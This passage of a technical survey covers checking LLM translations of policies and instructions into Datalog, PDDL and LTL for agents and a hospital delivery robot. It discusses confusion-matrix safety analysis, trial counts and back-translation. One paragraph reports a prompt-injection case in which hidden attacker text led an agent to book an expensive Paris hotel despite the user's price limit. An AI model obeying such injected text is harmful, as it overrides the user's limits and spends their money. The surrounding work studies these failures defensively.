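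That error was detected because the translator had written down the exception. If it had missed the later passage, the remaining rule would have been consistent, and the service would have rejected a correct answer about the refund without reporting a conflict. The policy itself also had gaps. It offered refunds for delays of at least five hours but didn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway could claim one.

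Reviewing a whole manual takes much longer. The translator produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. At two minutes per rule, reading them all once would take about 49 hours, not counting time to check how the rules interact. A hospital could reduce the work by separating out the few clauses that restrict the robot's movements and reviewing those first.

Some systems use formalized rules without enforcing them. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026), in *VERAFI*, translated accounting requirements into logic with Amazon's method and added the results to a language model's prompt. This raised accuracy on financial questions by 4.3 percentage points, but nothing checked the model's answers against the rules, so they could still violate them.

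### A translation that passed every recorded case

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, enforces its rules by intercepting each action that a software agent proposes, such as cancelling a booking, and blocking it if the policy forbids it. The policy is written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules. The agent is guaranteed to follow the policy as written if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and receives true facts. With a hand-written policy of several dozen rules, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models on airline customer-service tasks from 75% to 82%.

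The guarantee doesn't extend to the translation. For that, they built a separate pipeline:

- It numbers the requirements and checks for missing labels in both directions.
- It has a model describe each rule without seeing the source text, then compares the description with the requirement. This is back-translation.
- It checks the rules' assumptions about names and data formats against recorded runs. A rule with a wrong name may simply never apply, and it produces no error message. In the hospital, a rule about "Ward 3" would never apply if the cleaning system called the ward "W3".
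- It compares the policy's decisions in recorded runs with those of a language model that has read the original text, and revises the policy until the two agree or somebody rules that the model was wrong.

Back-translation also helped in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), where it found 26 of 31 errors and sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person.

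The team used the whole pipeline to produce five translations of the airline policy. All five agreed with the language model's decisions in every case used to build them. The team then tested each translation in 15 runs, five on each of three new tasks. The hand-written policy succeeded in all 15 runs, but only two of the translations did. The others succeeded in 14, 13 and 10.

Seven of the eight failures were cancellations that FORGE should have allowed. The original policy permits a cancellation in any of four situations: the ticket is in business class ($b$), the customer booked within the last 24 hours ($h$), the airline cancelled the flight ($a$), or the customer has insurance ($i$) and a covered reason such as illness ($r$). The main defect was to require a covered reason every time:

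$$\text{Original: } b \vee h \vee a \vee (i \wedge r) \qquad\qquad \text{In effect: } r \wedge (b \vee h \vee a \vee i)$$

Both formulas contain every condition from the text, so a reviewer who only checked that each condition was present would miss the mistake. The recorded cases did not reveal it either. The language model had judged all three attempted cancellations in them to be violations, so a rule that banned every cancellation would have matched those judgments. The same underlying model also served as both translator and judge, so a shared misreading would not have produced a disagreement.

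The hospital can avoid this with a few deliberately chosen test cases. For clause 4.2, the tests should cover an emergency and a routine delivery, each with and without deep cleaning in progress, which makes four cases. Only the emergency delivery during deep cleaning reveals a dropped exception. Amazon's service can generate test cases automatically from the combinations its rules allow, but a generator that works from the rules can vary only the variables they contain. If the translator left out the drying period, no generated case will cover a wet floor after the cleaners have gone, so somebody has to write that test from the document.

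Permissive errors may not be rare, even though all seven of those failures blocked legitimate work, because an overly permissive rule affects the result only if the agent tries the action it wrongly allows. This happened in a different experiment, which used a policy for travel bookings. An attacker's hidden text told the agent to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris, although the user had set a price limit. The policy had no rule about prices, so FORGE let three of these bookings through.

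### Leaving a term for a model to judge

Defining "emergency" in logic may be impractical, because the hospital would need to list every kind of urgent delivery in advance. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) leaves such terms in ordinary language. It turns a policy into a program in which code handles counting, conditions and exceptions, and a small language model answers narrow questions. For clause 4.2, the code could read the cleaning record and the robot's route, then query the model with "Is this delivery an emergency?"

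The system begins with a program consisting of a single question that covers the whole policy. It runs the program on labelled examples, works out which question or piece of code caused each error, and revises that part. To avoid the weakness in the airline test, other models look for places where the program and the policy differ after each revision and write new examples to expose them. Without these examples, accuracy fell by about 4 to 6 percentage points on three of four tasks and didn't change on the fourth.

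Mazza and Levi assembled the four tasks themselves. With the smallest model, the finished programs scored 78% to 87%, compared with 38% to 60% when the same model received the whole policy at once. Two large reasoning models scored 78% to 96% without any program, so the main benefit of the programs is that a cheap model can come close to an expensive one. The programs were also more consistent. In five repeated runs of one task, two open-weight models with the programs changed their answers on 5% to 7% of the examples, while the large models changed theirs on 26% and 37%.

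A small model can be consistently wrong, though, for example by treating every blood sample as an emergency. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that SCOPE's programs carry no formal guarantee, because their standard is a strong language model's reading of the policy. A proof about the surrounding code could still establish that the robot stays out whenever the small model answers "no". But the small model's judgment of what counts as an emergency would be another belief assumed without proof, and a wrong "yes" would send the robot onto the wet floor.

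The design therefore suits some terms better than others. A model could reasonably flag deliveries that look like emergencies, as long as a nurse or dispatcher confirms each flag before a ward is opened. Confirmation adds little work if emergencies during deep cleaning are rare.

### Action models from manuals

Documents also describe what a robot can do. Suppose its manual reads, "Release the sample rack only when parked at a counter." In the domain model, this rule becomes a precondition of the action for putting down samples. If the translator omits it, the planner can produce a plan that leaves samples in the middle of a corridor and counts them as delivered.

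In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write PDDL models of two standard planning domains and a household domain, with over 40 actions in total. Validators and people supplied corrections, and GPT-4 translated the models into ordinary language for people who couldn't read PDDL. Planners then used the corrected models to solve 48 tasks. The approach was attractive because people corrected the model once at the start instead of inspecting every plan.

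That correction could be laborious. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025), in *Planning in the Dark*, cite 59 rounds of expert correction for a single domain in Guan's work. That work used GPT-4 in 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to the effort needed with current models. Huang and colleagues also object that a lone expert may interpret an ambiguous description in a way the user didn't intend.

Their own method removes the expert from the loop:

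1. Several instances of a language model each write a version of every action, with settings that encourage variety.
2. A smaller model scores how closely each version matches the description of the action, and the program discards versions with low scores.
3. A planner tries combinations of the remaining versions and keeps those that yield a plan.
4. The program ranks the plans by the total score of the actions in their model.

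With ten instances, the method found combinations that yielded a plan in all three test domains. Filtering reduced 31,483 combinations to 1,051 and raised the share that yielded a plan from 11% to 23%. The variety sometimes reflected real ambiguity. In a domain about shelving books, some versions allowed books to be stacked together only if they shared a category, and others ignored categories.

The filter sets its cut-off by conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled examples to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen average rate, here 80% for each action. The hospital robot has three actions, so if errors were independent, the filter would keep all three correct versions only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

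Keeping only combinations that yield a plan favours permissive models, such as one that lets the robot "deliver" samples anywhere. Detecting such errors therefore depends on the similarity score. The team trained the scoring model on action descriptions with preconditions removed, negated or moved, and it became better at telling faulty versions from correct ones.

Four people with PDDL experience ranked the resulting plans without knowing their origin. Plans from the reference model had an average rank of 1.8 (1 is best), those from the automatic method averaged 3.0, and those that a language model had both written and ranked averaged 3.6. In a dungeon game, however, the assessors preferred the language model's plans even to the reference plans, because the former included picking up a sword, which the task didn't require. People who judge a plan by whether it looks sensible may not notice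 errors in the action model behind it.

Example plans offer a more direct test. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) improves generated models with feedback from known plans and from landmarks, which are facts that every valid plan must make true at some point. If a model rejects a plan that works, one of its rules is too strict, and if it accepts a plan that skips a landmark, it is too permissive. Someone has to supply the example plans, but a nurse who has never seen PDDL could describe how a delivery normally goes.

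The robot can also test an action model by acting. If it follows a faulty rule and releases the rack in the corridor, a check at the lab will show that the samples aren't there. The robot can't test a translation of clause 4.2 this way, because it would still deliver the samples on time if it crossed the wet ward.

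## Measuring whether the gap is larger than with earlier perception systems

Robots had unreliable perception long before language models, and engineers measured the perception gap in those earlier systems. They recorded how often a classifier confused one label with another, put those error rates into a model of the whole robot, and computed the chance that the robot would break a safety rule. The method gives a baseline for the newer systems, and its requirements show where a language model makes the gap harder to measure.

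### From test images to a chance of failure

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The team wanted to know the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees.

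They first divided the network's outputs into a few classes and ran it on 11,108 labelled images. The resulting counts form a *confusion matrix*, shown here for the heading as percentages.

| True heading | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

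Next, they replaced the camera and the network with these percentages. In the model, an aircraft heading right has a 37.7% chance of being estimated as "straight". They added the controller and a simple description of how the aircraft moves, which produced a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker then took less than a tenth of a second to compute the chance of reaching a failure state over 30 steps.

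TaxiNet chose the correct class only 70% of the time for heading and 62% for position. The system can tolerate many of these errors because the controller gets a new image at the next step and can correct its course. A hospital robot that checks Ward 3 once, from the nurses' station, gets no later image to correct a mistake. A perception score is therefore a poor measure of safety unless it is combined with how the robot uses the answer.

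### A robot at a waypoint

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measurements to design controllers. In one example, a robot stops at a waypoint where another moving machine may cross its path. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller makes the robot wait or go on.

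Their published numbers are enough for a calculation by hand. The other machine is nearby 80% of the time, and in 25% of those cases the two are on a collision course. On 49,000 simulated examples, the network missed 9.5% of the collision courses and raised a false alarm in 22.4% of the other cases. Suppose the robot waits after every alarm and then looks again, with the same chances as before. Write $q$ for the chance that it eventually sets off into a collision:

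$$q = \underbrace{0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.095}_{\text{missed collision course}} + \underbrace{0.8\,(0.25 \times 0.905 + 0.75 \times 0.224)}_{\text{waits and looks again}}\; q$$

This simplifies to $q = 0.019 + 0.315\,q$, so $q$ is about 2.8%.

| Design | Chance of collision | Average number of waits |
|---|---|---|
| never waits | 20% | 0 |
| waits after an alarm, perfect network | 0% | 0.25 |
| waits after an alarm, measured network | 2.8% | 0.46 |
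| goes only if the network is at least 80% confident of a clear path | 1.2% | 0.81 |

In each of the last three designs, the robot never sets off while it believes it is on a collision course. A proof about its beliefs would therefore give the same result for all three, although the chance of a collision ranges from 0% to 2.8%.

Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers as though the network were always right. These controllers' actual results differed considerably from the predicted ones. In a second example, a system that monitors whether a driver is paying attention, none of the predicted results met the team's limits on both risk and nuisance.

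### What the calculation depends on

A confusion matrix needs a fixed list of classes, with one row and one column for each. TaxiNet has five position classes and three heading classes. The team built a separate matrix for each set and treated position and heading errors as unrelated, which took 34 cells instead of the 225 in a combined matrix. Ten yes-no facts about a hospital have 1,024 combinations, so a full matrix would have over a million cells. Ten separate matrices would need only 40 cells, but they wouldn't show whether the errors tend to happen together.

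The test data must also resemble what the robot will encounter. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system that was trained in summer and then has to work in snow. Their guarantee applies only to the conditions they assumed.

Measurement also requires enough data. None of the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left produced the output "right", so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero. But a true error rate of up to about 0.14% is also consistent with that result. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but left out transitions they had never observed. They also couldn't get the calculation beyond four steps within two hours.

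*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limited data and changed surroundings. It replaces each error rate with a range that should contain the true rate, and the model checker assumes the worst values in each range. In one simulation, an agent with a noisy estimate of its target's position has to reach the target without hitting a barrier. The team collected 200 estimates at each of 576 positions. From the usual starting point, the method guaranteed a success rate of at least 69%, while the agent succeeded in every test run. A separate test gives a bound of 99.98% for the same grid, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so neither value deserves much weight.

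To check whether the guarantee still applies somewhere new, they collect data there and compute the probability that the new error rates fall within the old ranges. Where nothing had changed, this probability was 65% to 78%. When they shifted the agent's estimates by about 2.5 to 3 units, in a world 12 units wide, the probability fell to zero. The shift also reduced the agent's success rate to between 3% and 51%.

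The method separated these cases perfectly, but only because the team had excluded smaller shifts, which they couldn't clearly classify as inside or outside the original conditions. The reported probability is also a median over all positions, so in a hospital it could stay high even after the one ward that matters had changed completely.

Finally, the calculation assumes the perception component stays the same. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends Calinescu's method to changing surroundings by computing new controllers during operation. But in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) notes that estimates of how much an abstract model differs from reality still often assume a fixed data distribution.

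### Which problems are new

Some common complaints about language models, such as that their mistakes look valid, apply equally to older classifiers. TaxiNet also gives a valid answer every time, and if it outputs "straight" while the aircraft is turning, nothing in the output shows the error. A false `(confirmed_clear ward3)` from a language model is no harder to notice.

Mistakes in the specification are a larger change. Calinescu and colleagues fixed the requirement, at least a 90% chance of no collision, before they measured anything. If a language model writes the requirement, it can be wrong too. Write $\varphi$ for the rule the nurse intended and $\hat\varphi$ for the rule the module wrote. Then

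$$P(\varphi \text{ broken}) \le P(\hat\varphi \text{ differs from } \varphi) + P(\hat\varphi \text{ broken})$$

The older method estimates only the last term. Estimating the first term requires testing the module on instructions whose intended meaning is known.

The number of judgements has also grown, though not in every system. TaxiNet estimates the same two quantities from each image. A household run in ViPlan can need up to 120 answers about many different objects, and later answers don't necessarily correct earlier ones.

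The method does not work with an open vocabulary, because a confusion matrix has no row for a predicate that the model invents during an errand. This is another reason to keep the list of predicates closed for the facts that safety depends on.

A single misunderstanding that affects several outputs is harder to prevent. Suppose the same model reads the nurse's instruction and the camera image, and takes "being cleaned" to mean that a cleaner is visible. It uses that meaning both to write the rule and to answer the question about Ward 3. The two outputs agree, and the robot crosses a wet floor after the cleaner has stepped out. An engineer writing the rule could make the same mistake, but would make it independently of the classifier.

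Tests by An and colleagues suggest how strong such shared causes can be. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, out of 558 judgements of bad answers. If the translations had failed independently, at most about one wrong approval would have remained. A likely reason is errors in the policy rules that all three shared.

Wording is a further problem for language models but not for trained classifiers, which have no prompt to rephrase. In Huang and Zhang's tests, language models did worse when the descriptions sounded more natural. For the hospital, "Is anyone cleaning Ward 3?" and "Is the floor of Ward 3 wet?" need separate error rates, even if the designer uses the answers to set the same predicate.

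A trained classifier stays fixed until somebody replaces it, but the provider of a hosted language model may update it without telling the hospital. An update could change the error rates considerably, given how widely models differed in Guo and colleagues' tests on a robot arm. Mazza and Levi found that even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input.

### What a wider view is worth

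Older systems also miss everything for which they have no label, so none of this shows that the newer systems have a larger perception gap overall. Suppose the hospital's cleaners put out a wet-floor sign for 70% of cleanings. A trained classifier that recognises 99% of the signs then detects about 69% of cleanings. A vision-language model can also use notices, mops and buckets. If some such evidence is present for 98% of cleanings and the model interprets it correctly 93% of the time, it detects about 91% of them.

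In this made-up example, the language model misreads the available evidence seven times as often as the classifier, but it misses only 9% of cleanings, compared with the classifier's 31%. A test that used only pictures of wet-floor signs would favour the classifier. The test set should therefore start from actual cleanings and include whatever the robot could have seen or read at the time.

Context may also help with cases such as Farrell and colleagues' example of a perception error, a pedestrian pictured on the side of a bus. And a language model can answer that no predicate fits a request, as most models in Balyo and colleagues' tests did when a goal could not be expressed. An older classifier can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low, but the nurse can't tell from its refusal what is missing.

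Scores from separate studies can't show which kind of system is more accurate on the same predicate, which requires a direct comparison. TaxiNet's scores for aircraft headings and GPT-5.2's for household objects come from different questions, images and mixes of answers. ViPlan compared vision-language models with each other but included no classifier trained on its predicates.

A hospital could run the comparison itself. It would train a classifier on images from some wards, then test both systems on those wards and on one left out of the training data. It should count missed cleanings separately from false alarms, because the two errors have very different consequences. The unfamiliar ward matters because a trained system can lose accuracy outside its training data, as GinSign's text classifier did on object names it hadn't trained on.

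### Adding up the errors

If a task needs $n$ judgements, each is correct with probability $a$, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting everything right is $a^n$. For 120 judgements, this gives:

| Accuracy per judgement | Runs with no error |
|---|---|
| 98% | 9% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 89% |
| 99.96% | 95% |

The hospital errand needs fewer. Suppose the module writes the wrong goal 4% of the time and the wrong rule 1% of the time, and gets each of twelve facts wrong 1% of the time. These rates are illustrative. The chance of at least one error is

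$$1 - 0.96 \times 0.99 \times 0.99^{12} \approx 16\%$$

With a goal and a rule that are always right, errors in the twelve facts alone would still affect 11% of errands.

Most of these errors do no harm. Suppose cleaning is under way during one errand in ten, the only harmful wrong fact is a missing `cleaning(ward3)`, and a wrong rule means the module dropped the prohibition.

| Per 1,000 errands | Only facts can be wrong | Goal and rule can be wrong too |
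|---|---|---|
| at least one error | 114 | 158 |
| wrong goal | 0 | 40 |
| robot crosses a wet ward | 1 | 2 |

Letting the model write the goal and the rule doubles the number of wet crossings in this example, but wrong goals are much more common, with 40 cases. The zero in the middle column understates the older design's errors, because a nurse who chooses a destination from a menu can press the wrong button.

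The planner can also make an error more harmful than its frequency suggests. It searches for the most efficient permitted plan, so if a missing prohibition opens a shortcut, the planner will use it. Suppose ten wards each offer a faster route and all ten are being cleaned. If each cleaning fact has a 1% chance of being missing, the chance that at least one is missing is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. In that case, the planner will send the robot through a ward that is being cleaned because it appears to be free.

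### When independence misleads

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the lighting is so bad in one run out of 100 that the model gets all 120 answers wrong, and it gets everything right in the other 99 runs. Its accuracy is 99%, and 99% of the runs have no error. If the errors were independent, the same accuracy would leave only about 30% of the runs without an error. When one wrong answer is enough to spoil a task, clustered errors therefore spoil fewer tasks than a formula that assumes independence predicts.

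When a system relies on several checks, assuming that they fail independently can understate the risk that they all fail. Two checks that each miss 1% of wet floors would both miss the same floor once in 10,000 cases if their failures were independent, but once in 100 if they always failed together. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard to TaxiNet that rejected 17.9% of images, after which the system took another. If the system aborts after ten rejections in a row and the rejections are independent, the chance of aborting is $0.179^{10}$, or about three in 100 million. But fog that spoils one image would probably spoil the next nine too, so the real chance could be far higher.

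A designer can avoid assuming that errors are independent by working out the best and worst cases. The chance of at least one error can't be lower than the largest individual error rate or higher than the sum of all the rates. For the hospital errand, that chance is between 4% and 17%, however the errors are related, so the estimate of 16% is close to the worst case. For 120 judgements at 99% accuracy, the bounds are 1% and 100%. That range is too wide to be useful, so the designer has to test complete errands.

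### How many trials are enough

Testing complete errands captures the combined effect of all the errors, including those with a shared cause. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the *rule of three*:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 representative trials without a failure, the designer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. A single failure in those trials raises the limit to about 0.16%. One kind of judgement would need about 7,000 trials without an error to support the 99.96% accuracy in the table above.

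The trials have to include the dangerous situation. If cleaning is under way on 10% of errands, 3,000 ordinary errands include only about 300 in which the robot could miss it. If it misses none, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1%, ten times the 0.1% that 3,000 errands with cleaning under way would give. The hospital could stage more cleanings, but they would have to be as varied as real ones, with doors half closed and signs in the wrong place.

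A test on 3,000 camera frames may also provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. If the frames all come from ten cleaning sessions, and frames within a session tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to ten trials. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

Any such result applies only to the model version, prompts, parser and camera that the hospital tested. If any of these changes, the old trials no longer establish the limit. The hospital can store its test images and instructions with the correct answers and rerun them on a new model version, which takes much less work than staging the errands again. But the stored images won't show later changes, such as a refurbished ward or a new kind of sign, so the hospital also has to keep collecting new images.

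A smaller test can serve as an early warning. If an update raises the failure rate to 1%, a run of 300 representative cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Passing that test doesn't show that the rate is still below the original limit of 0.1%, which would take another 3,000 trials without a failure. If the provider can change the model without notice, the hospital won't know when to retest. It should therefore use a version that the provider has agreed not to change, or run the model on its own computers.

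## Checking a translation before the planner uses it

Thousands of test errands can give the hospital an average failure rate, but they can't show whether a particular translation is wrong. The system therefore has to check each translation before the planner uses it. The simplest checks take milliseconds and need only the file. The most demanding ones need a second reading of the nurse's sentence or some of her time.

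| Error in the translation | Cheapest check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| uses `mopping(ward3)`, which the domain doesn't define | parsing and type checks |
| omits `(link station corridor)` while Ward 3 is closed | the planner finds no plan |
| states a goal that is already true | the planner returns an empty plan |
| leaves "always" out of the cleaning rule | an example that the rule should reject |
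| sends the samples to the sleep laboratory | back-translation or a second translation |
| picks one of two meanings of "keep out" | a question to the nurse |

The table doesn't include the error of leaving out `cleaning(ward3)`. The nurse didn't say which wards the cleaners are in, so comparing the translation with her words can't reveal the omission. The translation has to be compared with the ward itself or a picture of it.

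### Parsing, types and simple logic

A parser rejects a file with a missing bracket, an undeclared object or an unknown predicate. If the designer has declared types such as *place* and *item*, a type checker also rejects `(at lab samples)`, which puts the lab inside the samples. But it accepts `(link lab corridor)` even when the correct translation is `(link corridor lab)`, because both arguments are places.

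A solver can also test whether any sequence of states satisfies a temporal formula and whether any violates it. If no sequence can satisfy the formula, or none can violate it, the formula is almost certainly a mistranslation.

These checks miss most errors of meaning. In the tests of *NeuroNL2LTL*, parsing and the two solver tests caught only 28% of the translator's errors, and the system's overall pass rate implies that they caught about 19%. In a sample of 100 missed errors, the most common fault was giving an operator the wrong scope, as when "before noon" attaches to the wrong half of the nurse's sentence.

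### Why finding a plan proves so little

If the planner finds a plan, the problem in the file has a solution, but it may still be the wrong problem. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They gave language models a domain file and a description of a task, such as stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms or painting floor tiles. Each model wrote the problem file, and a program compared it with a correct one.

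Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Knowing that a file had a solution therefore raised the chance that it was correct only from 24.8% to 26.3%.

Checking that a problem can be solved is an especially weak test of its translation in block stacking, because a robot hand can turn any arrangement of blocks into any other. In a hospital with locked doors, the check is more likely to catch a wrong goal because the goal is more likely to be out of reach. It can still miss errors, since a wrong destination such as the sleep laboratory may be as easy to reach as the right one.

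GPT-4o's low score is also partly due to a technical mistake. The models often added object types to files for domains that don't use them, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. GPT-4o therefore misunderstood the task less often than its 24.8% score suggests.

Two correct files can look very different, so the program can't simply compare the text. It works in three steps:

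1. It turns the starting state and the goal of each file into graphs, with a node for every object and every fact. Labelled lines connect each fact to its objects.
2. It completes the goals by adding every fact that must be true whenever the goal is. If there are only two blocks and the goal puts A on B, then nothing can be on top of A, so a file that omits "A is clear" has the same goal as one that includes it.
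3. It joins each starting graph to its goal graph and looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two files identical.

Zuo and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts all equivalent problems and no others, provided both files use the same action rules. It takes about 12 milliseconds per file, but somebody has to program the second step for each domain. It also needs a correct file for comparison, so a hospital could use it to score a test set but not to check a new errand.

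It would also have to change the third step, which ignores names. If the hospital's two laboratories had the same connections and travel times, a file that sent the samples to the wrong one would count as equivalent. Unlike blocks, laboratories aren't interchangeable, so "lab" should only match "lab".

Later results on the benchmark are better, but there is still a gap between the share of files that parse and the share that are equivalent. Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, tested 20 models on 13,203 of the tasks. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote an equivalent file about 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of files that parsed but one of the lowest shares that were equivalent, so a parsing score is not a reliable way to choose between models.

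In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a worked example and up to two chances to repair its PDDL file. They accepted a file only if it passed the parser, a check against the domain, the planner, the plan validator and a language model acting as critic. On Planetarium tasks, 58% of the files passed every check and 42% were equivalent to the reference. On another benchmark, whose descriptions state each fact in turn, 71% to 84% of the files were equivalent. Additional runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern of high acceptance rates and less consistent agreement with the references.

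### Empty plans and pictures of the starting state

An empty plan means the goal is already true, which is suspicious when somebody has just asked for something. Suppose the nurse says, "Take the samples to the lab and bring the rack back here." If the module writes only the rack's final position, `(at rack station)`, the goal is already true, and the validator correctly passes a plan with no actions.

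Kamale and Berenson (2026), in *PDDL-ART*, encountered this problem with engine maintenance. Their system uses a vision-language model to write both planning files from one demonstration, a task description and a list of action names. When the task is to unscrew an oil cap and screw it back on, the cap is fastened at the start and at the end, so the planner will return an empty plan unless the model creates a predicate such as "has been opened once".

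The system applies four checks before the simulated robot moves, and the model gets one chance to correct the files after each failed check:

1. A parser tests the syntax.
2. A planner looks for a plan and reports a failure if it finds none or returns an empty one.
3. The model compares the starting state in the file with the first image of the demonstration and lists any differences.
4. The model compares the plan with the task description.

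After that, the simulated robot carries out the plan. The model then checks whether each action's preconditions and effects hold at matching moments in the run and the demonstration. It can use tools that measure distances or retrieve earlier facts that the image doesn't show.

| GPT-5.5, average of six tasks | Plan found | Plan matches the demonstrated task |
|---|---|---|
| no checks | 82% | 55% |
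| the four checks before execution | 97% | 77% |
| all checks | 95% | 93% |

With OpenAI's o3, the planner found a plan for changing an oil filter in all ten trials, with or without the first four checks, but none of the plans matched the task. Adding the checks during execution raised the number of matching plans to six. That is encouraging for tasks a robot can safely rehearse, but a hospital can't safely test whether a floor is wet by sending the robot across it.

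Kamale and Berenson call the fourth check a proxy because, without an expert, it is hard to verify formally that the files and the demonstration describe the same task. The image comparison has a similar weakness because it uses the model that wrote the file. If the model missed a mop the first time, it may miss it again. The published results don't separate the effect of this comparison from that of the other three checks.

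For the hospital, the comparison should also include facts that the file leaves out. A model that only checks for evidence against the listed facts may miss a mop that suggests someone is cleaning Ward 3. Code can first write out the closed-world assumption as a statement, "Nobody is cleaning Ward 3", and then have the model compare that with the image.

### What repair can change

Planner feedback works best when the planner's failure points to a missing detail. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a delivery problem in which the model left out a connection between two places. The truck can't move, so the planner finds no plan. Their program turns the failure into an editing instruction, and the model adds the connection. The model can try up to five times.

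They tested this on 13 planning domains with four small or medium-sized models, before and after training them on similar tasks.

| Share of parseable files with a plan | Untrained | Trained | Trained, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25% | 77% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32% | 55% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 38% | 30% | 38% |

Most of the improvement came from training. However, training made GPT-OSS worse, and repair only partly reversed the loss. The share of solvable files returned to its earlier level, but the average overlap between the facts in each file and those in the reference was 32%, compared with 40% before training.

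The test included only tasks with a solution, so "no plan" always meant the model had made a mistake. In the hospital, "no plan" may be the right answer, as when the corridor is closed during cleaning. Jiang and colleagues instruct the model to preserve the task's meaning, but their loop stops as soon as the file has a plan, even if the model changed the errand to make a plan possible.

Rosa and colleagues' results suggest that this risk is real, even with a critic that checks for changes of meaning. In three domains involving deliveries and satellites, repair raised the share of accepted files from 40% to 42% but lowered the share that matched the reference from 67% to 57%. A file that doesn't match can still be a reasonable translation, so the drop in matches may overstate the damage.

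The hospital can let the model correct syntax freely, but code should reject any repair that removes a constraint or changes a fact on the closed safety list. If the planner still finds no plan, it can run once more without the cleaning rule, only to diagnose the failure. If it then finds a plan, the cleaning rule is blocking the errand, and the robot can tell the nurse that the only open route crosses a ward where cleaners are working.

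A translation that needed repair is more suspect, even if the repair succeeded. In NeuroNL2LTL's tests, 18% of repaired formulas were equivalent to the reference, compared with 29% of those that needed no repair. The system should therefore record repairs and check repaired files more rigorously.

### Examples that must pass or fail

A designer can test a rule on short invented runs of the robot, as a programmer tests code. Each run is a sequence of states, and a program checks whether the rule accepts it. For "keep out of any ward being cleaned", each of four example runs exposes a different mistake.

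| Example run | Correct result | Faulty rule that gives the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| from the station into Ward 3 during cleaning | reject | "always" is missing |
| through Ward 3 when nobody is cleaning | accept | Ward 3 is permanently closed |
| through Ward 4 during cleaning, while Ward 3 is dry | reject | the rule forbids only being in both wards at once |
| through a wet ward in the afternoon | reject | the rule ends at noon |

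Examples are most useful when they differ from a permitted run in only one respect. A run that breaks every rule at once would fail under almost any translation, so it wouldn't show which rule was mistranslated.

Someone has to decide the correct result of each test. For a standing rule, an engineer and a nurse can do that once, and the program can repeat the tests after every change. A new spoken instruction has no examples of its own. The language model could write some, but if it misreads "before noon" as limiting the prohibition, its examples will contain the same mistake. The standing examples still help, because the complete set of constraints should reject a run through a wet ward whatever the nurse asks for.

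### Translating the formula back into English

For back-translation, the model that describes the formula in English must not see the nurse's sentence, or it could repeat what she said instead of stating what the formula means.

Comparing that description with her sentence is also essential. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested a version without this step. A model translates a formula into English and back, and a solver determines whether the two formulas are equivalent. A wrong formula can easily pass, because an accurate description of it translates back into the same wrong formula. Clark and Katz also tested models that judged the formula directly against the sentence.

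| | Short rules: correct accepted | Short rules: wrong rejected | Long sentences: correct accepted | Long sentences: wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| formula to English and back | 90% | 22% | 1% | 99% |
| best single judge | 80% | 98% | 99% | 50% |
| majority of three judges | 99% | 61% | 99.9% | 27% |

The long sentences contained seven to ten predicates, and each wrong formula had a single error. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so a large current model would probably do better. Rosa and colleagues' critic was more capable, but its verdicts matched a manual review on only 13 of 24 files. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones.

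The description can also be produced without a language model. NeuroNL2LTL uses an intermediate language of fixed English phrases, such as "always", "eventually" and "if ..., then ...". The language model translates the requirement into these phrases, and an ordinary parser converts them into LTL. The same mapping converts LTL back into the phrases, so a reader can see what the formula means without the risk of errors from a second model.

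The guarantee covers only the conversion between the fixed phrases and LTL. The system can't verify that the language model chose the right phrases. Using the phrases does improve accuracy, however. When the researchers removed this intermediate language, the share of correct formulas fell from 28% to 17%.

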